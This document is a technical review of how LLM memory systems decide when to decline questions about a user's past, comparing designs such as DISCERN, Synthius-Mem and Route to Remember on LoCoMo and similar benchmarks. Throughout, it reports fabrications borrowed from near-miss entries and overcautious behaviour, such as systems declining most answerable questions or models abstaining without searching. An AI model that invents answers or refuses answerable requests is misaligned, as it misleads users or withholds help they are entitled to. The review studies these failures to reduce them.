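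Embedding similarity also doesn't reliably show which of two similar entries is correct. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), six embedding models ranked a current fact above an outdated, contradictory one only about half the time, no better than chance. *The Geometry of Agent Memory* (2026) cautions that similarity can't establish that an entry entails an answer.

A developer also needs labelled questions of both kinds to choose the threshold. They must choose it again after changing the embedding model, because similarity scores are distributed differently for each model.

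Some systems use more than the top score. Graphonomous' *LongMemEval Benchmark* describes a learned rule that uses the average of the top similarity scores, their spread and how quickly they fall. The system abstains when the scores are low and flat. It applies the rule before reranking, in which a second model reads the question with each entry and scores the pair. Graphonomous found that its reranker also raised the scores of irrelevant entries when there was no real match.

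Sun, by contrast, suggests this kind of rescoring to catch cases like the cloud-region question. The two positions are compatible. A reranker can detect a wrong surname that an embedding blurs, but if it was trained only to put the best entry first, its training did not reward giving every entry a low score. A developer who wants to use reranker scores for abstention should therefore test them on questions with no right entry. Even with its learned rule, Graphonomous did not abstain on a question for which the store held a near-synonym.

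Another option is to filter the entries one by one. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) uses a controller for coding agents that decides whether each retrieved memory should enter the prompt. The argument is that a wrong memory in the prompt is harder to see than a wrong answer, and it biases all the reasoning that follows. A filter strict enough to remove the Dr. Smith entry would stop the model from borrowing the frequency, but it would also remove the fact the model needs to suggest that the user may mean Dr. Smith.

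### A store that can return nothing

Unlike a top-$k$ search, a lookup in a structured store can return nothing. *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026) uses an empty result as the signal to refuse. The system sorts what it learns about a person into six domains (biography, experiences, preferences, social circle, work and psychological profile), each with its own fields. For a new question, a planning model picks the domains to search, and a rule-based tool looks for matching fields. If the tool finds none, the answering model has no related text to base an answer on.

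Synthius-Mem also keeps a separate record for each speaker. When LoCoMo asks what Caroline realised after her charity race, Synthius-Mem looks in Caroline's record, which should contain no such race. Melanie's remark about self-care is in her own record, so the model is much less likely to attribute it to Caroline.

An empty result proves that a fact never came up only if the store contains every fact from the conversations. Gadzhiev and Kislov argue that an empty result is reliable because the store contains only facts that came up in the conversations, but even if that were always true, it would guarantee only that the entries are correct. Synthius-Mem is designed to leave some facts out. Its extraction step drops peripheral details, such as the name of a restaurant the user mentioned once. If the user later asks for the name, the lookup finds nothing and the assistant declines a question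 that the conversations answer.

Even a small share of missing facts can make empty results unreliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and extraction misses the facts behind 10% of the other 950. A lookup that makes no errors will still return nothing 145 times, and 95 of those will be false declines. The reply "I have no record of that" would then be wrong about two times in three. Gadzhiev and Kislov let developers adjust the filter for uses such as medical records, but warn that a fuller store contains more irrelevant entries that retrieval could return instead of the right one.

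The lookup can also miss a stored fact. A therapist could be filed under health in the biography or under the social circle, and the planning model may search only one. Matching rules also involve a trade-off. If the tool requires the exact name, "Dr. Johnson" correctly returns nothing, but "my therapist" might also return nothing. If it accepts any doctor, it returns Dr. Smith, and the model gets the same near miss as before.

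Searching the original conversations before declining to answer can recover some lost facts. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) studies a model that searches documents for words that must appear. It argues that repeatedly finding nothing this way is a clearer sign of absence than a list of loosely related passages. An empty result for "Johnson" is hard to misread, but the search would miss Dr. Johnson if the user had only written "my dentist".

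### Terminal actions with gates

Ahuja and colleagues' system, DISCERN, combines a structured store with a search that can end in only four ways. The store keeps similar names apart, so Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems remain two linked entries. When a value changes, the store keeps the old one and marks it as expired.

To answer a question, a model has up to eight turns in which to call search tools. The tools can find similar names, look up facts, trace how a value changed and, as a last resort, read the transcripts. The model must finish by choosing answer, update, clarify or abstain. Let $C$ be the set of people or things the question could still refer to after the search. When only one remains, let $V$ be its current value for the requested attribute and $\ell$ the number of values it has had over time. The rule is

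$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{clarify} & \text{if } |C| \geq 2 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } |C| = 0, \text{ or } |C| = 1 \text{ and } V = \varnothing \\ \text{update} & \text{if } |C| = 1,\ V \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \ell \geq 2 \\ \text{answer} & \text{if } |C| = 1,\ V \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \ell = 1 \end{cases}$$

"What is Zephyron's revenue?" leads to *clarify*, because the question could refer to two companies. A question about Dr. Smith's fee leads to *abstain* if the user never mentioned one. "How often do I see Dr. Smith?" leads to *answer* if the memory store contains only the fortnightly sessions. In the full LongMemEval history, where the sessions later become weekly, the same question leads to *update*, and the reply gives the new frequency and mentions the old one.

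Before the user sees anything, a set of gates checks the model's choice. If the model tries to abstain without having searched, the system rejects the attempt. Otherwise, a model could decline whenever a question looked difficult. If the question doesn't give a full name, the model must check for similar names before it answers, but the gate doesn't determine what that check finds. When the model declines, fixed code selects "clarify" if several candidates remain and "abstain" if none do. Every answer must also cite its evidence. The system sends an uncited answer back once, and abstains if the citation is still missing.

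For Dr. Johnson, the search finds no such person but may return Dr. Smith as a similar name. If Dr. Smith stays in $C$, there is exactly one candidate with a current value, so the formula alone would wrongly produce the answer "every two weeks". When the exact name is absent but a similar one exists, a separate guard in DISCERN replaces the answer with a clarifying question, such as "I have no record of a Dr. Johnson. Do you mean Dr. Smith?"

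The citation requirement wouldn't catch the error by itself, because the model could cite the Dr. Smith entry. A person or a program still has to check that the cited evidence supports the answer.

The guard works only if the system treats the two names as similar. When DISCERN links names in the store, it gives 60% of the weight to name overlap and 40% to embedding similarity. If overlap is counted by word, the two Zephyron companies share two of four distinct words, while "Dr. Smith" and "Dr. Johnson" share one of three. If the score for the two doctors falls below the threshold, Dr. Smith may never become a candidate, and the model should abstain. The danger is that the name check finds nothing but a general memory search still brings up Dr. Smith. The system then relies on an instruction again, because DISCERN's prompt forbids answering with a similar entity's facts.

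DISCERN needs a model that uses tools well, and it usually needs several tool calls per question. The rule also relies on a store written by a language model, so an extraction error can still lead to the wrong action. The model may recover a missing fact by searching the transcripts before its turns run out.

### Checking a drafted answer

A system can also let the model answer first and check the result. *Route to Remember* developed a method called verify-then-regenerate for an unusual kind of memory. It trains a small set of extra weights for each user, so that the model can answer questions about that user without retrieving anything. Weights can't return an empty list, however, and the model tends to supply a plausible value for a fact it never learned. The system therefore keeps a text store as well and uses it to check each answer:

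1. The model drafts an answer from the user's extra weights.
2. The system searches the text store twice, once with the question and once with the draft, and keeps the five closest entries from each search.
3. A verifier compares the draft with the entries that the draft retrieved and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported.
4. A supported draft goes to the user. Otherwise, the original model, without the extra weights, writes a new answer from both sets of entries.

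Searching with the draft helps because a statement such as "You see Dr. Smith every two weeks" resembles a stored fact more closely than a question does. The study also tested whether the question alone could be used to choose between trusting the weights and trusting the text store, but similarity scores were almost the same for right and wrong answers. Checking the draft adds evidence that the question lacks, because the draft contains the model's claim.

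For Dr. Johnson, the draft might be "You see Dr. Johnson every two weeks." Searching with that sentence retrieves the Dr. Smith entry, the most misleading evidence available, because it now matches the frequency as well as the topic. If the verifier detects the wrong surname, it labels the draft unsupported, and the original model tries again with the Dr. Smith entries provided. That model then has to decline or correct the name, much as it would under a plain instruction. If the verifier misses the wrong surname, it labels the draft supported and the system returns the fabrication.

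The check depends on the text store being accurate, complete and current. A false entry about Ms. Petrenko's fee would support a false draft. A missing entry can cause the system to throw out a correct draft, and the rewritten answer may then be a false decline. Outdated entries also cause problems, so *Route to Remember* merges old values into the current ones before checking. Without that step, the verifier labelled many more drafts as conflicting.

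Ordinary retrieve-and-generate systems can use a simpler version. In REMORA's algorithm, if the retrieved records don't entail the draft answer, the system replies that the memory isn't available. This avoids writing a second draft, but if the first is badly worded, the user may not get an answer that the records contain.

### Combining an instruction with an output gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, joins an instruction to decline with a numerical check on the output. The check uses three signals, each between 0 and 1. Self-consistency, $A$, is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. Paraphrase stability, $P$, measures how much the answer overlaps with the answer to a reworded question. Citation coverage, $C$, is here the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The system calculates a "support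 deficit",

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3},$$

and blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. It also declines whenever the instructed model declines.

The gate is good at blocking unstable guesses. If a model with no relevant memories answers that the user has two siblings, then one, then three, $A$ is 0.33 and $C$ is 0. With $P$ at 0.3, $S$ is 0.79 and the gate blocks the answer.

A fabrication borrowed from a real entry is much harder to catch. The model may say "every two weeks" for Dr. Johnson every time, with most of the words coming from the Dr. Smith entry. With $A = 1$, $P = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, $S$ is only 0.10. Hintsanen found the same weakness when two sources disagreed, because the model consistently picked one side. The instruction may catch such a case, which is why the system uses both the instruction and $S$. But either one can trigger a decline, so the combined system inherits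 the false declines of both. In Hintsanen's tests, false declines came only from the instruction. With three samples, the combined system makes about 22 model calls per question.

Setiawan tested another output check, which compares the model's answer from retrieved text with its answer from training alone. The system abstains if the model is confident in both answers and they disagree. This can expose a false claim about a famous singer, but it helps little with personal memories. The model's training contains nothing about the user's doctor, so the model should have little confidence in its unaided answer, and the system then keeps the answer from the retrieved text.

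### Training on unknown facts

Training can make declining part of the model's own behaviour. For each fact it stores in the weights, *Route to Remember* generates three kinds of question and answer. For Dr. Smith's fortnightly sessions, they might look like this:

| Kind of example | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How frequent are my sessions with Dr. Smith?" | "Every two weeks." |
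| Counterfactual | "Why did I choose monthly sessions with Dr. Smith?" | "Your sessions are every two weeks, not monthly." |
| Unknown | "What does Dr. Smith charge?" | "You haven't told me that." |

The model declined to answer only because of the unknown examples. When the researchers removed them, it invented an answer to almost every question about an unrecorded detail. In a smaller test, doubling the number of unknown and counterfactual examples helped with unrecorded details but made the model worse at questions that required inference.

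Training of this kind evidently taught the model which sorts of question to decline, but not how to detect a missing fact. As training on new sessions overwrote older facts, the model continued to decline questions about details it had never learned. When asked about facts it had learned and then lost, however, it mostly gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) counts a question as unknown if the model fails to answer it correctly, even when the text it is given contains the answer. This suits a developer who wants a model to recognise the limits of its own ability. In a memory system, this definition would label a question about Dr. Smith unknown whenever the model misread the entry, which would train the model to decline an answerable question. Declining may be better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't teach the model to read the entry or check the surname.

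Labels based on the conversation history fit the task better. The paired questions about Ms. Orlova and Ms. Petrenko would make useful training examples, because only the name determines whether the model should answer. The developer would have to keep the test pairs out of the training data, or the model could score well by remembering particular names.

### Rejecting a premise takes a second check

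To decline, a system needs to establish only that it can't find the answer, but to reject a premise, it has to identify what the question assumes and test that separately. Lookups for Dr. Johnson's visits and Dr. Smith's fee both return nothing, but only the first question contains a mistake worth correcting. DISCERN's rule distinguishes the two cases, since $C$ is empty for the first and contains Dr. Smith for the second. It still abstains on both, and the near-miss guard separates them only if it finds a similar name.

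*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes the usual procedure for questions about general knowledge. A model lists the question's assumptions, checks each against evidence, and writes a response based on the results. One version first turns the question into a statement to make the assumptions easier to see. For example, "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" becomes "I see Dr. Johnson with some frequency", which assumes the user has a Dr. Johnson and sees that doctor more than once. The history supports neither assumption, so the assistant can correct the premise and mention Dr. Smith.

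This tends to fail at the checking step. Wang and colleagues found that models often rejected true assumptions because they couldn't verify them. For example, a question about Dr. Smith's fee assumes that Dr. Smith charges one, which the user may never have said. A strict checker would reject that assumption, though the user only needs to be told that the fee isn't on record. A memory system can avoid some of these errors by checking the people and events in the question and accepting ordinary background assumptions.

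False objections matter because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions people had asked chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13. Those questions weren't about memory, and the share could be quite different for questions that are. Still, if a checker runs on every question, most of the questions it checks will probably be sound.

The wording of a correction should also match the evidence. If the history never mentions Dr. Johnson, the assistant can say "You haven't mentioned a Dr. Johnson." Saying "You don't see a Dr. Johnson" would be another unsupported claim, since the user may have a dentist by that name. The firmer wording is justified only if the history contradicts the premise, for instance if the user said Dr. Smith was their only doctor.

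A model should answer some parts of a question and abstain on others when the available text answers it only in part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions. An example is "How often do I see Dr. Smith, and what does each session cost?" when the user has mentioned the frequency but not the price. A system that chooses one action for the whole question will either withhold the frequency or try to answer both parts and risk inventing a price. It would do better to split the question and decide separately whether to answer each part.

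## What comparisons with retrieve-and-generate show

Published scores for plain embedding retrieval on LoCoMo's adversarial questions range from about 5% to 98%. The highest is from the DISCERN paper by Ahuja and colleagues, and a middling one is from *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system of the same name. All four systems in the table search by embedding similarity and have a model answer from the results, with no separate step for declining to answer.

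| Study | Answering model | Text retrieved | Adversarial questions handled properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Route to Remember* | Qwen3.5-9B | 5 extracted entries | 4.7% |
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 messages | 61.2% |
| Gadzhiev and Kislov | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 whole sessions | 95.9% |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Top-ranked passages | 97.5% |

Adding an abstention path would look like a large improvement over the 4.7% system but could barely improve on the 97.5% one. A claim that a design beats retrieve-and-generate therefore means little until we know which version it was compared with.

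### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison gives both systems the same answering model, conversation history, evidence, answer prompt and judge, so that only the abstention path differs.

Changing only the retrieved evidence can change a score substantially. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) retrieved from raw conversations, using the same prompt and varying only the embedding model. The overall score on LongMemEval rose from 63.2% to 78.0%, while the score on BEAM barely changed. The study also had to fix BEAM's judge prompt, which left out the question, and it instructed the judge to accept a statement that the information is missing as a proper response to an abstention question.

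Mem0's results depend heavily on the other conditions. Mem0 declined 97.1% of the adversarial questions in Ahuja and colleagues' test but 8.1% in Shu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different answering models, and Shu and colleagues counted a refusal only if the system gave no answer or used the phrase "no information available". An LLM judge in Shu and colleagues' study passed 46.6% of Mem0's responses to the same questions, so the counting rule may explain a good part of the gap.

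Some abstention paths depend on how the store works, so evaluators can't always hold the evidence fixed. When they can't, the cleanest test is to switch the path on and off within one system.

### DISCERN on its own benchmark

Ahuja and colleagues meet most of these conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers for DISCERN and eight other systems, and the same four judges graded them all. One baseline's answers came from an earlier run, and the judges graded them again. The prompts are harder to compare because the paper prints DISCERN's, which forbids answering with a similar company's facts, but not the baselines'.

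The table gives results on ENT-310 for six of the nine systems. HippoRAG2 links facts in a graph, and agentic retrieval lets the model run several searches before it answers.

| System | Unanswerable questions declined (of 100) | Answerable questions declined (of 210) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 91 | 6 | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| HippoRAG2 | 73 | 9 | 0.890 | 0.802 |
| Embedding and keyword retrieval | 79 | 21 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
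| Embedding retrieval | 76 | 19 | 0.800 | 0.779 |
| Agentic retrieval | 62 | 3 | 0.954 | 0.752 |
| Mem0 | 99 | 182 | 0.352 | 0.520 |

DISCERN failed to decline 9 unanswerable questions, while HippoRAG2 failed to decline 27. The 95% intervals for their recall, roughly 84% to 95% and 64% to 81%, don't overlap. Both figures are averages over three runs, whereas the other systems ran once.

Mem0 has the highest recall, 0.990, but it also declined 86.7% of the answerable questions. Recall alone would make it look like the safest system in the test.

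Agentic retrieval wrongly declined the fewest answerable questions. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable, about 70% of its declines would be correct, compared with 63% of DISCERN's. DISCERN would still decline far more of the unanswerable questions.

Ahuja and colleagues also report that DISCERN leads on the answerable questions, scoring 0.861 against 0.806 for the best baseline. These scores are averages that give equal weight to four groups of questions, including a group of only 15 ambiguous questions. DISCERN got 12 of those 15 right, and no baseline got more than 6. Across all 210 answerable questions, DISCERN got about 184 right, compared with 189 for the extract-and-retrieve baseline and 187 for agentic retrieval.

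The researchers chose equal weights because the easy recall questions would otherwise outweigh the hard ones. This is reasonable for measuring disambiguation. But someone who mostly asks ordinary questions would get no more correct answers from DISCERN than from a simpler system, and perhaps slightly fewer.

DISCERN also had a home advantage. The same team planted ENT-310's confusable company names and built the guard that handles them.

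### The same systems on LoCoMo

The team then ran the systems on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions without adjusting DISCERN. In the table, the share of right answers is the average of the published accuracies for each category, weighted by the number of questions in it. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and declines.

| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: not declined | Abstention F1 |
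|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic retrieval | 53% | 44% | 3% | 22% | 0.827 |
| DISCERN | 74% | 23% | 3% | 23% | 0.820 |
| HippoRAG2 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 28% | 0.805 |
| Embedding retrieval | 44% | 22% | 34% | 2.5% | 0.618 |
| Mem0 | 12% | 36% | 52% | 3% | 0.515 |

Agentic retrieval matched DISCERN at abstention without any of DISCERN's gates, so on these questions a capable model that can search repeatedly seems to do about as well as one with an explicit abstention path. DISCERN's large lead on ENT-310 may depend on the near-miss company names that its guard targets.

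Agentic retrieval gave almost twice as many wrong answers to answerable questions as DISCERN did. About 60% of the difference in right answers comes from questions about dates, where DISCERN scored 71% and agentic retrieval 9%. DISCERN has a tool that turns phrases like "last week" into calendar dates, which probably explains more of this gap than anything in its abstention path.

Simple embedding retrieval wrongly answered only 11 of the 446 adversarial questions, compared with about 102 for DISCERN, but it also declined about 527 of the 1,540 answerable ones. When a single search misses the evidence, a cautious model outputs "I have no record of that" more often than a fabricated answer, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about retrieve-and-generate. Such a system would benefit more from better search than from another reason to decline, which would make it worse.

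### What the gates add

Ahuja and colleagues also ran DISCERN with the gates off and varied how many turns the model had for searching. Their overall scores on ENT-310 imply these results for the two kinds of question:

| Maximum turns | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 74% | 88% |
| 8 | 93% | 79% |

With one or two turns, the model could hardly gather any evidence and declined nearly everything. With eight turns, it became useful but also began to answer questions it should have declined. A longer search has more chances to turn up another company's revenue, so the search depth that improves recall probably also causes some of the fabrications.

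Turning the gates back on raised the score on unanswerable questions from 0.79 to about 0.96. This is the most direct evidence that an explicit path helps, because the store, the model and the search tools stayed the same.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The ablations used one run and one judge, and 0.79 looks low. Removing a single search tool raised it to between 0.84 and 0.89 for four of the five tools listed, and so did some changes to the number of tools per turn. There is no obvious reason why so many changes should help, so part of the difference may be chance. The complete system also scored 0.91 when four judges graded three runs. The gates may therefore add anywhere from a few points to 17 points.

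The gates can't have caused many refusals of answerable questions, since the complete system declined only about six of them. The tool that looks for similar names also seems to matter. With the gates still off, removing it raised the share of unanswerable questions that DISCERN answered from 21% to 28%.

DISCERN's advantage also depends on the model. In a comparison across four models, HippoRAG2 had the higher overall score on three:

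| Answering model | DISCERN | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.610 | 0.716 |

Different judges graded the two systems, and DISCERN's Sonnet score is the same as in the run without gates, so the small differences on the Claude models mean little. The drop on the other two models is too large to dismiss and is consistent with DISCERN needing a model that uses tools well. With Sonnet 4.6, DISCERN makes an average of 5.7 tool calls and takes an average of 7.6 seconds per question.

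### Verify-then-regenerate

*Route to Remember* uses the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, to extract facts, manage the text store and answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the answers. The table compares the full method with its two components, which are the facts stored in the model's weights and the text store that checks them.

| Questions | Weights only | Embedding retrieval | Verify-then-regenerate |
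|---|---|---|---|
| HaluMem, details never mentioned (339) | 81.7% | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| HaluMem, premise contradicts a fact (304) | 76.0% | 58.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluMem, all (1,438) | 59.9% | 47.8% | 66.1% |
| LoCoMo, adversarial | 10.6% | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| LoCoMo, all (1,586) | 46.9% | 31.3% | 60.4% |

The same retrieval system correctly handled 89.1% of HaluMem's unanswerable questions but only 4.7% of LoCoMo's. HaluMem's questions ask for details the user never gave, such as a salary, while many of LoCoMo's attach a real event to the wrong person. Differences in the data and grading may account for some of the gap, but a high score on absent details is evidently weak evidence of how a system will do on near misses like LoCoMo's.

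The 99.4% is less informative about the checking step than it seems, because the verifier sent all 339 of those drafts for rewriting. Every final answer therefore came from the original model reading retrieved text. The ten-point gain over ordinary retrieval could come from the extra search or from the instruction to reply from the evidence. Rewriting every answer without a check would show which. The verifier also rejected 42% of the drafts about basic facts. When the researchers included repeat questions from later sessions, rewriting corrected 814 wrong answers and made 277 right ones wrong.

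Some of the measured improvement over the weights alone comes from grading errors. The researchers found that when the judge marked an answer about an unmentioned detail as a hallucination, about a fifth of the time it was a valid abstention. Correcting for this raises the score from 81.7% to about 85%.

On LoCoMo, the whole gain comes from the adversarial questions. The paper's table shows scores in the other four categories falling by 1.0 to 4.9 points, although the paper describes those categories as unharmed. This is probably a good trade, since the adversarial score rose by more than 60 points.

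The loss on contradicted premises is more worrying, because there the system should correct the user. Retrieved text may make models less likely to challenge a question's premise. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of abstention with retrieved documents, found that premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without retrieval, compared with 13.8% after a single search and 17.5% after repeated searching. The benchmark's questions were not about a user's past, but a premise-correction score would be worth reporting separately in any memory test that adds retrieval.

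### Refusal examples and warning signs in the question

The largest single effect in *Route to Remember* came from including refusal examples in the training data. An ordinarily fine-tuned version of the model handled 88.4% of questions about unmentioned details when trained with these examples. When trained without them, it handled 0.8% after 100 training steps and 3.4% after 200.

The refusal examples also lowered accuracy on basic facts, which at 100 steps was 14.6% with them and 24.6% without them. The difference was similar for questions about updated facts. Perhaps the model learned to decline too readily, or the examples took up training that would otherwise have gone to facts. In the smaller test that doubled the refusal and correction examples, the score on unmentioned details rose by only about five points, while the score on questions that combine several facts fell from 33% to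 22%.

The signals available before the model answered did little to help choose between the weights and the text store. The question's similarity to the best stored entry averaged 0.735 when the model's answer from its weights was correct and 0.741 when it was not. A classifier trained on features of the question improved overall accuracy by less than one point.

Another signal measured how probable the model found a fixed refusal sentence after reading the question. It ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 91.8% of the time, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 51.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers wanted to use the signal to choose between two memories, and it failed at that. The result is fairly encouraging for abstention, though, because the signal does help tell whether an answer exists.

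Consistency between repeated answers was an unreliable sign of accuracy. On questions about unmentioned details, accuracy reached 97.1% when the answers were 95% to 99% consistent, but fell to 40.4% when they were perfectly consistent. Refusals vary a little in wording, whereas a model that mistakes the user's surname for a middle name can repeat the error identically every time, so a gate based on consistency would let it through.

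### Synthius-Mem's 99.55%

Synthius-Mem, which treats an empty lookup as a reason to refuse, has the highest published score of any system here on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, with 440 of 442 right. Gadzhiev and Kislov, who work for the company that makes it, ran the test. GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and judged the answers. The scoring accepted "a refusal or hedge", so some hedged guesses may have counted as correct.

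The baselines used a different answering model, Gemini 3 Flash, and also did well on these questions. Embedding retrieval scored 95.9%, and a running summary of the conversation scored 97.7%. Synthius-Mem's lead over embedding retrieval is about 16 questions.

Gadzhiev and Kislov rightly dismiss the summary's score as trivial, because a system that has lost most of the conversation will refuse to answer almost any question. The summary answered only 6.9% of questions about single facts, compared with 96.7% for Synthius-Mem.

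The Synthius-Mem paper doesn't report a false-decline rate, but its other figures show the highest that rate could be. An overall score of 94.37% on 1,813 questions means the system answered about 1,271 of the 1,371 answerable ones correctly, so it declined at most about 100 of them, or 7.3%. If the judge was reliable, Synthius-Mem combines a low fabrication rate with good recall, which none of the paper's baselines did.

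The ceiling covers only the questions in the test, which leaves out 173 of LoCoMo's questions. False declines are also likely to be more common on questions about the minor details that extraction discards. Synthius-Mem scored 57.66% on questions about minor details, and lookups that returned nothing would explain many of the misses.

Gadzhiev and Kislov attribute the result to the lookup returning nothing, but they changed the store, the retrieval method and the answering model all at once. To test their explanation, they would need to keep the same store and model and replace the lookup with a search that always returns the closest entries.

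### Less text, more declines

The amount and form of the retrieved text can change the abstention score even when the abstention path stays the same. The table gives three examples, the first two on LoCoMo and the third on the shorter version of HaluMem.

| Change | Study | Unanswerable questions right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 3 messages instead of 10 | Shu and colleagues | 61.2% → 73.1% | 73.0% → 67.2% |
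| Remove event summaries from REMem | Shu and colleagues | 66.8% → 88.1% | 76.2% → 48.9% |
| Give the model extracted facts instead of raw dialogue | *Route to Remember* | 46.6% → 72.6% | 54.2% → 57.6% |

In the first two cases, the model declined more because it had less information, and the overall score fell. Extracted facts scored better than raw dialogue on both measures, but slightly worse on every kind of answerable question. A short list of facts makes it easier to see that something is missing, but it also leaves out detail.

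These effects complicate the claim that REMem is better at refusing. REMem stores event summaries and facts in a graph, and its agent searches them in several steps. It has no separate action for declining, so a refusal is just one of the answers it can give. Shu and colleagues compared its refusals on LoCoMo with those of two other systems:

| System | Refusals | Refusals on answerable questions (approximate) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
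|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMem | 344 | 92 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Graphiti | 954 | 583 | 38.9% | 83.6% | 53.1% |
| Mem0 | 90 | 54 | 40.0% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

REMem refused far fewer answerable questions than Graphiti, so it is the better balanced of the two. But this comparison leaves out plain embedding retrieval. In the paper's separate results for adversarial questions, REMem scored 66.8% and plain retrieval 61.2% under the LLM judge. When plain retrieval was limited to three messages, it scored higher than REMem, at 73.1%.

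REMem also sometimes declined to answer when its search had found the evidence. This accounted for 18 of the 100 LoCoMo errors that Shu and colleagues examined, and more searching wouldn't have prevented them.

### How far an instruction goes

If the prompt for only one of the two systems tells the model to decline, the comparison may measure just the effect of that instruction. Hintsanen tested this effect more directly than the studies of memory systems did, by adding an instruction to abstain, a numerical gate, or both to the same three models. The table gives the share of 50 questions that each handled correctly.

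| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |

Most of the reduction in hallucination came from the instruction. Adding the gate gained two points, or one question, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and nothing on the other models. Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the instruction alone had already reached zero. Hintsanen also says that the gate adds no value if a larger test finds no improvement over the instruction.

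A second test gives better evidence for the gate. It had 100 questions with no supporting text, so the right response was always to abstain. GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to do so but abstained on only 62 without the gate, compared with all 100 with it. The other two models already abstained on all 100. A gate can therefore help when a model ignores its instructions. But with no answerable questions, the test couldn't show whether the gate would also block good answers.

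The questions were hand-written, the models are old and there was no memory store. Still, the result suggests that comparisons should at least give the retrieve-and-generate baseline a clear instruction to decline, because a developer can add one in a minute.

### Whether better models make the path unnecessary

Early evidence was against skipping the gates and waiting for a model that declines when it should. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Moving from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama family had almost no effect on abstention. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, and giving them more room to reason generally didn't help. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped. These models are well out of date, and the judge was only 88% accurate.

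Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a possible reason. They interrupted small reasoning models partway through maths problems with missing information. The models could often explain what was missing, yet still answered when allowed to continue. Adding a separate step that monitored the model's internal signals and intervened raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.5 points. The prompt already told the models to say "I don't know", so the added step increased abstention beyond what the instruction alone had achieved.

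Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu and colleagues gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task to carry out and one to decline. On average, the models successfully carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have and declined 59.1% of those they should have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. These tasks involve actions such as payments, and newer models have since replaced the leaders.

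Some newer models instead abstain too often. In the multiple-choice test from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions that had a right option, and the Claude models on 36% to 49%. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and by 11 for Astra. The models therefore differ mostly in how cautious they are in general. The questions test scientific knowledge, however, whereas a memory system can show the model the evidence it needs.

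The best support for waiting comes from *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on questions about satellite images. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the available evidence, and each model tried them three times.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
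| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol almost always declined when they should have, and rarely otherwise. This suggests that some current models can decline without outside help, though the sample was only twelve questions and missing satellite evidence is a different problem from a surname that nearly matches.

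GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the unanswerable questions, but it stopped too early on recognition questions. When it declined one, it had usually made only two tool calls, and in 95% of those runs it hadn't viewed an image. It declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time.

For a model like this, the useful part of DISCERN's design may be the gate that rejects a decline when the model hasn't searched. Two quick searches might satisfy that gate, so a developer would probably have to require a more thorough search. None of these studies tests such a gate on a user's conversation history. A good test would run near-miss questions and their answerable twins on one current model with the gates on and off, keeping the store, search tools and instruction to decline the same.
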